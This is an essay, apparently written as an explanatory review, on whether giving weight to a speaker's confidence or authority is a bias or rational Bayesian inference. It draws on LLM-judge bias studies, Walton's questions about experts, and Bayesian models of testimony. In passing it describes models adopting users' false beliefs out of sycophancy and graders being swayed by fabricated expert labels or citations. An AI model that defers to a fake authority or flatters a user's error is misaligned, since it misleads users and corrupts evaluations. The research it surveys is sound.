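# Sensitivity to Confidence and Authority in Arguments: Bias or Rational Inference

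## What the question is, and when using a cue counts as a bias

People give more credit to an argument when its author sounds sure, holds a title or writes with care. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, do the same. Researchers have several names for this habit, including authority bias and the confidence heuristic, and most of the names imply a mistake. Probability theory doesn't by itself make the habit a mistake, though. If confident speakers are right more often than hesitant ones, a speaker's confidence is evidence, and a listener who ignores it loses information. Whether using such a cue is a bias is therefore partly an empirical question about how often such speakers are right, and it also depends on what the listener is trying to judge.

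A town council receives two notes about a bridge. The first is unsigned and reads: "I could be wrong, but I think the cracks in the deck are growing, and I doubt that a bridge with growing cracks is safe for lorries, so this one probably isn't." The second is signed by a structural engineer and reads: "The cracks in the deck are growing. No bridge with growing cracks is safe for lorries. This bridge is not safe for lorries." Both notes give the same two reasons for the same conclusion, but a councillor finds the engineer's more convincing.

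Nothing so far shows that the councillor has erred. The writer who says "I could be wrong" is telling her how sure they are, and has presumably looked at the bridge. She learns from the other writer's signature that this writer knows what growing cracks do. Tone and signature are both *cues*, meaning features of an argument other than its content. The councillor is the *judge*, which can be a person or a language model.

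### What a cue is worth

Bayes' rule is the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Its odds form, for which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* is a good introduction, takes a single multiplication:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of one half is odds of 1 to 1, and two thirds is odds of 2 to 1. A cue's likelihood ratio is the share of true claims that come with the cue divided by the share of false claims that do.

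Suppose that 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones are made in a confident tone. The likelihood ratio for the tone is 80/40, or 2. If a judge initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, her odds are 1 to 1, and the confident tone raises them to 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds. Among 100 true and 100 false claims, 120 would sound confident, and 80 of those would be true. A cue that is equally common among true and false claims has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

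The 80% is the share of true claims that sound confident, which is easy to confuse with the share of confident claims that are true. The second share is 67% in this example, and it would drop to 18% if only one claim in ten were true to begin with. Statisticians call the 80% figure a "likelihood", a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* describes as unfortunate but by now unavoidable.

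Hedging is informative too. If every claim sounds either confident or hedged, 20% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones are hedged. A true claim is therefore one third as likely to be hedged as a false one, so hearing a hedged tone lowers a 50% prior to 25%. A judge who uses the cue perfectly will give the same argument a 67% chance of being right if it is worded confidently and a 25% chance if it is hedged. This assumes that the cue is still as informative once she has read the argument, which it may not be.

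The ratio of 2 measures *cue validity*, which is how strongly the cue goes with correctness in a given population of claims. It could be higher among engineers reporting on bridges and close to 1 among people selling used cars. *Cue weight* is how far a judge's verdict moves when only the cue changes. It can be measured on the same scale, because dividing the judge's odds after the cue by her odds before it gives the ratio she is acting on. If the true ratio is 2, a councillor who goes from 50% to 90% on tone alone gives the cue too much weight, since she behaves as if the ratio were 9, and one who stays at 50% gives it too little, since she behaves as if it were 1.

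A judge can know that a cue is good and still give it no weight. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 language models two conflicting sources with different track records. They asked which source had the better record. Separately, they asked which report to believe, then swapped the records to see whether the model changed sides. Several models named the better source almost every time, but their responses to the swap ranged from not moving to reversing completely.

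### Truth and validity are different tasks

The councillor could be asking whether the bridge is unsafe or whether the conclusion follows from the reasons, and cues bear very differently on these two questions.

An argument is logically valid when its conclusion cannot be false if all its premises are true. Without the hedges, both notes have the same valid form, and they would still have it if the engineer were lying about the cracks. Suppose the same engineer signed this argument instead: "Every unsafe bridge has growing cracks. This bridge has growing cracks. So this bridge is unsafe." That argument is invalid whoever signs it, since safe bridges might have growing cracks too. The validity of a fully stated argument depends only on its premises and conclusion, not on the author's confidence. Confidence does bear on whether the premises are true, and therefore on whether to believe the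 conclusion.

Two qualifications apply. First, most everyday arguments leave premises out, and a speaker's standing may be a reason to think the missing premise is sound. Second, a reader who cannot follow a two-hundred-page proof may sensibly take a mathematician's word that it is valid. That trust is a substitute for checking, so it adds nothing for someone who has checked every step correctly.

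Tests of language models as graders often mix the two tasks. The best-known set of tests is CALM, which Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) built in *Justice or Prejudice?* to look for twelve biases in models that grade other models' answers. One of the twelve is "fallacy oversight", in which the grader attends to the final result and ignores broken reasoning. Their example is an answer that correctly says 3.8 > 3.11 but gives as its reason that 3.8 has fewer digits. For most of the other biases, the grader picks the better of two answers, and "better" includes being correct, so evidence about correctness is relevant. As Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) describe the grading instruction in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, it tells the model to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, but does not include citations among the things to ignore.

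### Four ways to go wrong with a cue

The word "bias" tends to cover several different faults:

1. The cue carries no information, and the judge moves anyway. The order in which two answers appear is such a cue when someone has shuffled them. So is a badge that an experimenter hands out regardless of merit.
2. The cue carries information, and the judge gives it the wrong weight. Too much is the familiar case. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, explain factual sycophancy this way: a model adopts a user's false belief because it gives the user's bare assertion more weight than the assertion deserves as evidence. Too little is equally an error, and the councillor who shrugs off the engineer's signature commits it.
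3. The judge counts the cue twice. Five neighbours who repeat what one inspector told them are one piece of evidence, and a judge who updates on each of them has used it five times. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) deals with a less obvious version. A person tells a chatbot her hunch, the chatbot supplies examples chosen to fit the hunch, and she treats them as independent support. She applies Bayes' rule without a slip at every step. Her mistake lies in what she assumes about where the examples came from.
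4. The judge uses the cue for a task to which it is irrelevant. Suppose the councillor reports that the engineer's note is *better reasoned* than the unsigned one. She is wrong about that, since the reasoning is identical, and may be quite right that the engineer is likelier to be correct about the bridge.

These faults need different proof. If a judge's verdict on validity changes when only the tone changes, that is enough to show that the judge is using tone to assess validity, because an argument's validity does not depend on its tone. Showing that a judge gives a cue too much weight requires knowing how informative the cue was.

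### The label-swap test

Most studies of authority bias in language models change the label on an answer, leave the answer itself unchanged, and check whether the model's verdict changes. In CALM, a model first compares two answers, one of which the researchers consider better. They then attach a plausible book reference invented by GPT-4, with an author, year and page number, to the worse answer and ask the model for a second verdict. According to Ye and colleagues, a difference between the two verdicts "indicates the presence of bias". Their main score, the robustness rate, is the share of verdicts that stay the same, and the ideal is 100%.

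Other studies vary the recipe. *The Silent Judge* (2025) and *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) exchange labels such as Expert, Human, LLM and Unknown between two answers, count the changed verdicts, and also check whether the model mentions the label when it explains its choice. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 192,000 assessments of statements whose stated author they varied, and found that models which agreed closely when blind to the source stopped agreeing once they were told one. (Agreement is not accuracy, so this alone does not show that the blind verdicts were the better ones.)

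*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) states the question most formally. It calls a judge "cue-invariant" if its rankings and explanations have the same distribution whatever the labels, with the texts held fixed. In the paper's five conditions, the judge sees no label, the true label, the inverted label, a credible-looking but meaningless badge, or the inverted label followed by the true one.

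### Why a moved verdict does not show an error

A judge who used the 80%/40% cue perfectly would have a robustness rate of zero on such a test. Starting from an even prior, she would accept a claim when it sounds confident, because it is then 67% likely to be true, and reject it when it sounds hedged, because it is then 25% likely. Her verdict would flip for any prior between one third and three quarters. A judge who ignored tone would score 100%. Yet when half the claims are true and tone is the only evidence, the judge who uses tone is right on about 70% of claims and the judge who ignores it on about 50%.

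*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that the verdict moves further as the label grows more impressive, from a hedged source to a verified one. This gradient doesn't establish bias, because a judge who weighed sources well would show it too.

The labels in these experiments are fake. The book does not exist and the expert never looked at the question, so within the experiment the cue is useless or misleading. But the judge has no way of knowing this, so following the cue does not by itself show a bias, just as a doctor who acts on a laboratory report forged by an experimenter has not shown that she trusts laboratories too much.

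In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions, then repeated each question with a sentence such as "A subject expert chose option X", where X was a wrong answer. With the expert sentence, the models switched to X on 41.1% of the questions they had previously got right. But they had answered only 49.2% of all the questions correctly unaided, so a real subject expert might well have known better. The measure also covers only questions where the model was right and the "expert" was wrong, so deferring could only do harm. Ravikiran and Vohra state that their measure does not prove all deference irrational. To judge that, they write, one would also need the model's confidence, the source's verified competence and evidence specific to the task.

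According to Shapira and colleagues, whether a change of mind was warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer is true. Credible evidence sometimes supports a false answer, and an unsupported assertion is sometimes true.

Part of the change in verdicts may not come from the label. Language models sometimes change their verdict when someone sends the identical prompt twice, so Lukassen and colleagues, who reran CALM's tests in October 2026, subtract the flips that repetition alone produces. They also put the invented citation on the better answer as well as on the worse one. Typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, rated the cited answer lower. When the citation is only on the worse answer, as in CALM, this distrust of citations looks like good judgement. Lukassen and colleagues take no position on whether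 it is a bias, because the citations were invented, some were implausible, and only a test with real ones could settle the question.

There are still reasons to want cue invariance. In the experiment by Tapwal and colleagues, the judge sees the source document and both summaries, so a label can add little. Tapwal and colleagues also point out that anyone who can sway a grader with a badge can steer an evaluation without improving the text. For that reason alone, an organisation might reasonably want its graders to ignore even an informative label. But this supports a rule for graders, and a model that breaks the rule may still be reasoning well about which answer is correct. Tapwal and colleagues class labels, badges and stylistic hints as "non-evidential" before the experiment begins, but whether using these cues is bias or inference depends on whether they are evidence.

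To test whether a shift is an error, a study needs something besides the shift, such as evidence that ought to outweigh the cue. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with models that could inspect the work they were grading. In its leading example, the judge queries a database, confirms that all 200 rows have arrived, and then fails the job because a false note attributes a negative verdict to a domain expert. This looks much more like giving the cue too much weight, especially since the study's two Claude models had usually stated the right conclusion before deferring. But the note's claim is only that *some* requirements were unmet, and a cautious judge might suspect one that it had not checked.

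Another option is to measure the shift against a standard. *BASIL* (2025) scores sycophancy in two ways. The descriptive score measures how far the model's belief moves when the prompt contains an opinion, and the normative score measures whether the move takes the model further from the Bayesian answer. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, pair both true and false claims with both real and fabricated citations, which shows whether a model responds to a citation's quality or only to its presence.

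Zhang and colleagues assign no correct answer to their unresolved conflicts and score only the change in the model's choice. In their design, a model that never changes its choice is suspicious, because it keeps believing the same report after the sources have swapped records.

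## A Bayesian model of trusting an expert

Logic textbooks long classed the appeal to authority as a fallacy, called *argumentum ad verecundiam* ("argument from modesty"). On this view, only the engineer's findings about the deck, not her signature, could be a reason to think the bridge is unsafe.

Few scholars of argument still hold this without exceptions. As Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, tells it, researchers went through many real appeals to expert opinion and found a large share of them reasonable but *defeasible*, meaning that further information can overturn them. People have to rely on physicians and scientists, and sometimes go badly wrong by doing so. Walton, a philosopher of argument, therefore wanted a way to tell the good appeals from the bad. He wrote the argument out as a template (this source is an expert in the field, the source asserts the claim, so the claim is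 plausibly true) and attached six critical questions to it:

1. How credible is the source as an expert?
2. Is the claim in the source's own field?
3. What exactly did the source assert, and does it imply the claim?
4. Is the source personally trustworthy?
5. Do other experts agree?
6. Does the assertion rest on evidence?

According to Walton, one of the most common faults in everyday appeals to experts is failing to name the expert, which leaves most of these questions unanswered. He also thinks people ask them too rarely. Questioning an expert looks presumptuous, and a clever arguer can exploit that. He advises people to question experts rather than simply decide whether to trust them.

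The list gives the questions to ask, but not how much an unsatisfactory answer should weaken the argument. If the engineer is highly competent but only fairly honest, for example, the list doesn't show whether the councillor should believe her a little less or not at all. Deciding that requires a theory in which arguments have degrees of strength.

### The same form can be strong or weak

Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, propose using probability theory to judge how strong an argument is. They start with the argument from ignorance, another textbook fallacy, such as "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." People often accept an argument of the same form, "This drug is safe, because nobody has found any side effects." Hahn and Oaksford trace the difference to the probabilities involved. Nobody has a test that would detect ghosts or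 rule them out, so we should expect no disproof whether or not they exist, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Drug trials, however, can detect side effects. Suppose a single trial would expose a harmful drug 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. One clean trial then takes a judge from 50% to 59% confidence that the drug is safe, and ten independent clean trials take her to 97%.

They treat slippery-slope arguments the same way, but also take into account how bad the outcome would be. "Legalising cannabis will lead to more heroin use" is a stronger objection than "legalising cannabis will lead to more listening to reggae", even if both effects are equally likely. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) extends the account to circular arguments and presents experiments on all three forms.

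*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) reports a pair of experiments in which 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport. In each dialogue, one character tries to convince another, and participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be. The experiments varied whether the argument was positive or negative, how strongly the listener already believed the claim, and where the evidence came from. Arguments citing a research body's view received an average rating of 5.58, compared with 3.21 for those citing a television street interview with passers-by. The other two factors shifted the average by about a quarter of a point or less, in the directions that the Bayesian account predicts.

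The second experiment, with 72 undergraduates, tested the unusual form of the ghost argument, in which the absence of a denial supports a positive claim. Hahn and colleagues use a staff picnic to show why this form can be sound. "Smith hasn't said he's not coming" is weak evidence that he is coming if nobody has replied to the invitation, but nearly conclusive if everybody else has. Participants also judged that the form's strength depends on the case. They gave 6.16 out of 10 to the argument that a book is on the shelf because the library catalogue doesn't list it as absent, and only 4.0 to the more ordinary negative argument that it is not there because the catalogue doesn't list it as present.

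Hahn and Oaksford acknowledge that Bayesian probability is not a complete theory of good argument. But it lets us evaluate an appeal to authority by asking how likely the speaker would be to make the statement if it were true, and how likely if it were false, rather than whether the argument's form is valid.

### The network

In *The appeal to expert opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016) turned Walton's template into a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which directly influence which. Their network has arrows to the speaker's report from three yes-or-no unknowns: whether the claim is true, whether the speaker is an expert, and whether the speaker is trustworthy. Expertise here means being able to give good information, and trustworthiness, or honesty, means not deliberately giving bad information. Together they make up the speaker's reliability.

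*Trump supported it?!* (Madsen, 2016) sets out the calculation for a similar network. The calculation needs a prior probability for each of the three unknowns and eight conditional probabilities. The eight are the judge's estimates of how often each of four kinds of speaker (honest expert, honest non-expert, dishonest expert, dishonest non-expert) would assert the claim if it were true, and how often if it were false.

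The judge doesn't know which kind of speaker she has in front of her, so she averages over all four, weighting each by its probability. For a true claim:

P(report | true) = P(report | true, expert, honest) × P(expert) × P(honest) + the matching product for each of the other three kinds

She does the same for a false claim, and the first result divided by the second is the report's likelihood ratio.

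Walton's questions about expertise and field bear on P(expert), and his question about trustworthiness bears on P(honest). Other experts' views would be treated as further reports. Madsen writes that Harris and colleagues suggest these two characteristics may be enough when nobody else is taking part in the conversation.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. An honest expert affirms the claim 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A dishonest expert does the reverse. A non-expert, honest or not, guesses and so affirms the claim half the time, whether it is true or false. The judge is 80% sure that the speaker is an expert and 90% sure that the speaker is honest.

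If the claim is true, the probability of hearing it affirmed is 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) + 0.2 × 0.5, which is 0.756. If it is false, the same sum gives 0.244. The ratio is about 3.1, so a judge who started at 50% ends at 76%. When only the probability of honesty changes, the results are these:

| P(honest) | P(report if true) | P(report if false) | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
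|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.756 | 0.244 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.372 | 0.628 | 0.6 | 37% |

Expertise makes a report more credible only if the speaker is more likely than not to be honest. With e for P(expert) and h for P(honest), the probability of the report is 0.5 + 0.4 × e × (2h − 1) if the claim is true, and 0.5 minus the same amount if it is false. Because e and (2h − 1) multiply, expertise has no effect when h is 0.5 and makes the report less credible when h is lower. At h = 0.3, a judge who becomes certain that the speaker is an expert should believe the speaker even less than before, because the likelihood ratio drops from 0.59 to 0.52.

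This depends on what a dishonest expert does. The dishonest expert in the example reliably says the opposite of the truth, so their report is evidence against the claim. A partisan, such as a salesman, affirms the claim whatever the facts are. If a dishonest expert instead affirms 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, with everything else unchanged, the likelihood ratio is 1.6 at P(honest) = 0.5 and 1.3 at 0.3, and it never falls below 1. So the councillor should consider both whether the engineer is honest and what she would say if the bridge were safe.

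The report also changes what the judge should think of the speaker. Suppose the judge gives a startling claim a 5% chance of being true before the first speaker, the one who is probably honest and expert, affirms it. Her belief in the claim then rises to 14%, while her confidence that the speaker is honest falls from 90% to 71% and her confidence that the speaker is an expert falls from 80% to 63%. These changes all come from the same calculation, so she isn't counting the report twice.

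### Do people reason like the network?

Harris and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants read an appeal to expert opinion and then rated how convincing the claim was. The ratings were "broadly consistent" with the network's predictions. Madsen reports that the participants read dialogues and that the experts were strangers described as either completely trustworthy or untrustworthy. The answers became noisier when the dialogue included someone who disagreed with the expert.

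Madsen tested the model with people about whom the participants already had opinions. In the summer of 2015 he asked 252 American voters online how trustworthy and how expert they considered the presidential candidates Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders, Jeb Bush, Marco Rubio and Donald Trump. He also asked for the eight conditional probabilities, for instance how likely a completely trustworthy and expert person would be to support a policy that is in fact good. The participants then read dialogues about an unnamed policy in which one speaker has no idea whether it is good and the other mentions that a candidate has publicly supported or attacked it. After reading, they gave the probability that the policy was good. Madsen assumed a prior of 50% and took every other number the network needs from the participants' answers, so he had nothing left to adjust to make the predictions fit.

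Trump's support lowered the average belief that the policy was good to 31%, and his attack raised it to 64%. Sanders's support raised it to 65%. Participants, most of them Democrats, had on average rated Trump 18 out of 100 for trustworthiness and 20 for expertise. Putting those averages and the average conditional probabilities through the network gives 31% for his support and 66% for his attack, very close to the participants' actual beliefs.

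The model's predictions accounted for 82% of the variation in the group averages, but there were only ten averages, one for each combination of candidate and stance. For individual participants, they accounted for 46% of the variation when the candidate supported the policy and 32% when the candidate attacked it. Madsen kept the data from people who had answered 50 to every conditional question or had apparently reversed the scale, which lowers the individual fit.

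He then ran a second study with 511 people, who heard from Bush and Sanders one after the other. The fit to the averages was still fair, at 69%, but the predictions explained less than a fifth of the variation among individuals. The order of the two candidates also mattered. In the network, order makes no difference because each report simply multiplies the odds by its own ratio. But in three of the four comparisons, people's final belief differed by 7 to 12 points depending on who spoke last. Madsen suggests that people gave extra weight to what they had heard most recently, and concludes that they are not perfect Bayesians.

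The same network did well in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model* (Madsen and Wong, 2023), which tested it against a theory from social psychology. According to that theory, people attend mainly to the argument when they think hard and to cues such as the source when they don't. The 260 participants read about a fictional woman whom a man advises on buying headphones or hiking shoes, choosing shares or betting on a horse. In some versions she was experienced and had a lot at stake, and in others she was a novice with little at stake. The man's honesty, his expertise and the quality of his argument also varied. The source and the argument affected beliefs in both groups. A reliable adviser raised the average belief by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an unreliable one, described as meaning to deceive, lowered it by 0.17. As in the table above,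 people took a deceiver's advice as a reason to believe the opposite.

The source had more than three times the effect of the argument's quality. Madsen and Wong point out that this may be because their materials described the source in two statements and the argument's quality in one. Their test of the rival theory is also weaker than it looks, because they varied how much thought the fictional buyer would give the advice, not how hard the participants thought.

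### How far a doubtful source can carry good evidence

In the examples so far, a speaker simply asserts something. More often a speaker reports evidence, and a judge has to weigh both the evidence and the speaker. The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann formalized this problem in 2003. Hahn, Harris and Corner adapted their treatment in *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009), using a network with a single yes-or-no variable for whether the source is reliable. Averaging over that variable gives one likelihood ratio for the evidence and its source together.

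Source reliability and the strength of the reported evidence therefore interact, and each adds most when the other is high. The interaction also limits how far a report can raise belief. Suppose that the judge is 60% sure that the source is reliable and that an unreliable source reports at random. Even if the evidence would be conclusive coming from a perfect source, the probability of the report is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a judge who starts at 50% can't get past 80%, however strong the reported evidence is.

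Hahn and colleagues tested for the interaction with 97 sixth-form students in South Wales. In one of the four scenarios, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty found no side effects. Dave read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "wowee.com". Both the number of experiments and the source affected how convinced the students thought Jimmy should be, and fifty experiments reported in *Science* scored higher than the two effects added together would predict.

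The other experiment asked 120 undergraduates about their own beliefs before and after they read an argument for an energy drink. The argument came from either a consumer watchdog or the junk email, and it cited laboratory tests, quoted athletes, or only praised the drink's bubbles. The source made a statistically significant difference only for the athletes' endorsements. Hahn and colleagues show that this is compatible with their account, because the same evidence moves a middling belief further than one already near the top or bottom of the scale. But the prediction is rather permissive, since a better source can add more or less than a worse one, depending on where the person's belief lies on the scale. The study also did not measure how reliable the students thought each source was.

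What a speaker leaves out can also matter. In an example that Hahn and colleagues take from related work, a reference letter says only that James is punctual and polite. If the referee knows what a university looks for, this counts against James, because such a referee would have mentioned his ability if he had any. The same letter from someone without that knowledge might have no effect.

### Attacking the speaker

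An appeal to authority raises the judge's estimate of a source's reliability. An *ad hominem* argument, which attacks the speaker instead of the claim, is meant to lower it. The textbooks also listed this kind of argument as a fallacy, but on the Bayesian account it is legitimate to the extent that the attack bears on the speaker's expertise or honesty.

Walton borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock between two ways of defeating an argument. A *rebutter* gives a reason to think that the claim is false. An *undercutter* breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, if an object looks red but turns out to be lit by a red light, it may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so. Most personal attacks, if they work at all, are undercutters. Suppose the councillor learns that the engineer owns shares in the firm that would build the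 new bridge. The councillor now has less reason to believe that the old bridge is unsafe, but no new reason to believe that it is safe. The engineer might have called it unsafe whether or not it was, like the partisan in the earlier example and unlike the liar. The attack would support the opposite conclusion only if the speaker were wrong more often than right.

*Because Hitler did it!* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) examines the *ad Hitlerum* argument, which holds that something must be bad because Hitler favoured it. On a Bayesian reading, the argument's strength depends on how well Hitler's approval distinguishes bad ideas from good ones, and this varies a great deal with the kind of idea. In three experiments, people's ratings responded to the factors that the Bayesian analysis identifies as relevant. The researchers also derived predictions from participants' own stated probabilities.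 They describe the results as the first quantitative support for the approach that doesn't rely on fitted parameters.

Pragma-dialectics, a rival to the Bayesian account, treats a fallacy as a breach of the rules of reasonable discussion. Trying to silence an opponent with an insult breaks those rules, whatever the insult's value as evidence. *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* describes an experiment that compared the two accounts by rerunning a pragma-dialectical study with ratings of how far belief changed. A Bayesian model could describe the results, but the rules could not explain them. The two accounts are less opposed than this result suggests, because someone can break the rules of a discussion by raising a fact that is good evidence about the speaker.

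### Where the numbers come from

The network needs eleven probabilities, and critics ask where they will come from. The philosopher Mizrahi argues that appeals to expert opinion are weak because an expert's judgement that something is true doesn't make it significantly more likely to be true. In this framework, he is claiming that the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and only data on how often experts are right can settle that. Walton objects that Mizrahi considers only the barest version of the argument, "an expert says so", and leaves out the further premises that come from the critical questions. In effect, Walton wants a separate likelihood ratio for each kind of expert, rather than Mizrahi's single ratio for all of them.

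An ordinary judge seldom has such data and has to estimate from outside whether somebody is an expert. *Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts* (Martire, Neal and colleagues, 2025) describes this as essential and difficult. People can do some of it when they are given the relevant information. In *Judging experts* (Martire and Montgomery-Farrer, 2020), 25 Australian magistrates and 22 lay people found an expert opinion more persuasive when the expert's field, specialty, ability and trustworthiness were of high rather than low quality. The sample is small, and people outside a courtroom may not be given this information.

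The numbers that people do supply can be peculiar. These are the average conditional probabilities that Madsen's participants gave in his first study, with the ratio that each pair implies:

| Kind of speaker | Would support a good policy | Would support a bad policy | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy expert | 80% | 23% | 3.6 |
| Trustworthy non-expert | 58% | 42% | 1.4 |
| Untrustworthy expert | 35% | 60% | 0.6 |
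| Untrustworthy non-expert | 18% | 71% | 0.25 |

These answers imply that dishonest, ignorant politicians are the most consistently wrong. But backing bad policies so consistently takes some ability to recognise them, and a non-expert has little of it. In the invented example above, a dishonest non-expert's endorsement had a ratio of 1, so it was no evidence either way. Madsen's participants treated it as stronger evidence against a policy than an honest expert's endorsement is for one. Some may have been thinking of politicians who want bad things as well as misjudging them. Even so, a good part of Trump's strong negative effect comes from the row for dishonest non-experts, because that row gets most of the weight when both of a candidate's ratings are low.

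The choice of arrows also builds in the assumption that expertise and honesty are independent of each other and of whether the claim is true. An engineer who owns shares in the firm that would rebuild the bridge may be honest about other subjects but not about this bridge, and a single number for honesty can't represent that.

Defenders of the model can reply that the judge needs these estimates whichever method she uses, and that using the network at least requires her to state them. Two councillors who disagree about the engineer can then find out whether they disagree about her competence, her honesty or the bridge itself.

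### What a good fit shows

When the predictions match people's ratings, this shows that the ratings are roughly consistent with one another, as probability theory requires. It doesn't show that people are rational about authority. Someone who believes all engineers are dishonest, and so discounts what they say, would fit the network perfectly and still misjudge whether a bridge is safe. In the terms used for cues, these studies compare the weight a judge gives a cue with the validity she *believes* it has. They don't measure its actual validity, because no fact decides whether Madsen's unnamed policy was good.

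Most of the fit statistics also fail to detect the error that matters most here, which is giving a cue the wrong weight. A regression measures how well answers correlate with predictions, so judges who always moved half as far as they should would still fit perfectly. Averaging can also make the fit look better than it is, because one person's overreaction cancels another's underreaction. This may partly explain the drop from 82% to between 32% and 46% in Madsen's first study.

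In a classic set of experiments, people watched an experimenter draw coloured chips from a bag and estimated which mixture of colours it held. They changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule requires, and psychologists called them conservative. Hahn and colleagues suggest in their 2009 paper that participants may not have fully trusted the experimenter, with some reason, because the "random" draws were typically fixed in advance. If so, smaller changes are correct. But researchers who can choose the level of trust afterwards can make almost any under-reaction look rational, so this explanation is convincing only when trust has been measured separately, as in Madsen's studies.

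## Whether the source still matters once the argument has been read

The engineer's signature gave the councillor a reason to think the bridge unsafe. But the engineer also gave an argument, and a councillor who has read it and found it good may have nothing more to learn from the signature. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, argued for this in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007).

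He compares two pairs of speakers. Barry is a famous geologist and Charles is a fourteen-year-old delinquent. Each makes a surprising claim about rocks without reasons, and a listener named Arthur gives Barry's claim a probability of 90% and Charles's 10%. David and Ernie each make a surprising claim about physics. David supports his with a detailed argument and references, while Ernie's argument relies on unsupported leaps. Arthur again gives the first claim 90% and the second 10%.

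Arthur then learns that Barry and Charles have equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, and that David and Ernie have the same credentials. Barry now has at best a small advantage over Charles, but David still has a large one over Ernie. Someone who knows only the speaker's authority still wants to hear the argument, but the authority adds little for someone who fully knows the argument.

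### The chain from truth to expert

Probability theory explains this asymmetry with a relation called screening off, which Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, takes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. One fact screens off a second if the second is evidence for a claim on its own but adds nothing once the first is known. Weatherson's example is a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The prints are evidence of guilt because they suggest the suspect was there. If the detective already knows the suspect was there during the crime, the prints add no further evidence of guilt.

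In Yudkowsky's example, a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time while the sprinkler is on. If we know only that it is night, we should give a slippery pavement a probability of 9%. If we know that the sprinkler is on, we should give it 90%, and learning that it is night should not change this, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

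Yudkowsky draws the same kind of chain for arguments. One arrow goes from the truth of a claim to the quality of the arguments for it, because true claims tend to have better arguments. A second arrow goes from the quality of the arguments to the expert's belief, because experts examine arguments and change their minds. No arrow goes straight from the truth to the expert. An expert's belief is therefore evidence for the claim only because it suggests that good arguments exist, and a judge who has fully grasped the argument already knows how good it is:

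P(true | argument, expert) = P(true | argument)

A cue doesn't have one fixed likelihood ratio. An expert's endorsement could have a ratio of 3 for a reader who hasn't seen the argument and 1 for a reader who has checked it completely. To find out how much evidence an endorsement gives a reader, we would have to compare how often experts endorse true and false claims whose arguments look equally good to her.

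### Where the chain breaks

The equation holds only if the graph is right and the judge knows how good the argument is. In practice, at least one of these conditions usually fails.

The expert may have evidence that isn't in the text. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by having Ernie say that his argument is the best he could give to anyone and contains everything he took into account. Few real speakers could say that. The engineer's note is three sentences long, and she may know from inspecting a hundred decks which cracks are harmless. In the graph, this adds a second path from the truth to her belief, one that doesn't go through the note. Yudkowsky agrees that good authorities are more likely to know of any counterevidence, and that some steps in an argument rest on intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. He would therefore give a statement about probability slightly more credence from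 E. T. Jaynes, an authority on Bayesian probability, than from himself. He adds that stronger arguments easily outweigh this advantage, and that he has found an error in one of Jaynes's books.

The premises may themselves be testimony. The councillor can check from her desk that the engineer's conclusion follows, but she has to rely on the engineer's report that the cracks are growing. Suppose she trusts that report at 76%, the figure from the earlier worked example, and is certain that bridges with growing cracks are unsafe. She should then be at least 76% sure that this bridge is unsafe, and rereading the note won't make her any surer. Her doubt about the engineer has moved from the conclusion to a premise. When Arthur looks up Barry's references, he also relies on whoever wrote them.

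Finally, the judge may misjudge the argument. Yudkowsky assumes that Arthur knows enough to understand all the technical arguments. A listener who knows too little can't evaluate them, so the speaker's authority matters a great deal. Most readers understand such arguments only in part, so authority should still matter somewhat to them.

### A judge who is right 70% of the time

Suppose that half of the arguments a judge reads are sound, meaning that they are valid and have true premises. She recognises 70% of the sound ones and mistakes 30% of the unsound ones for sound. If an argument seems sound to her, the probability that it is sound is 0.7.

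Now an expert endorses the argument. The expert approves 75% of sound arguments and 25% of unsound ones, so the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3. The expert's mistakes are independent of the judge's. The endorsement therefore raises the judge's odds that the argument is sound to 7 to 1, a probability of 0.875. A judge who checked arguments perfectly would already be certain, so the endorsement would add nothing. The table shows the results for judges of different ability.

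| Arguments the judge classifies correctly | Seems sound to her | Seems sound, and the expert endorses it | Seems unsound, but the expert endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 82% | 67% |
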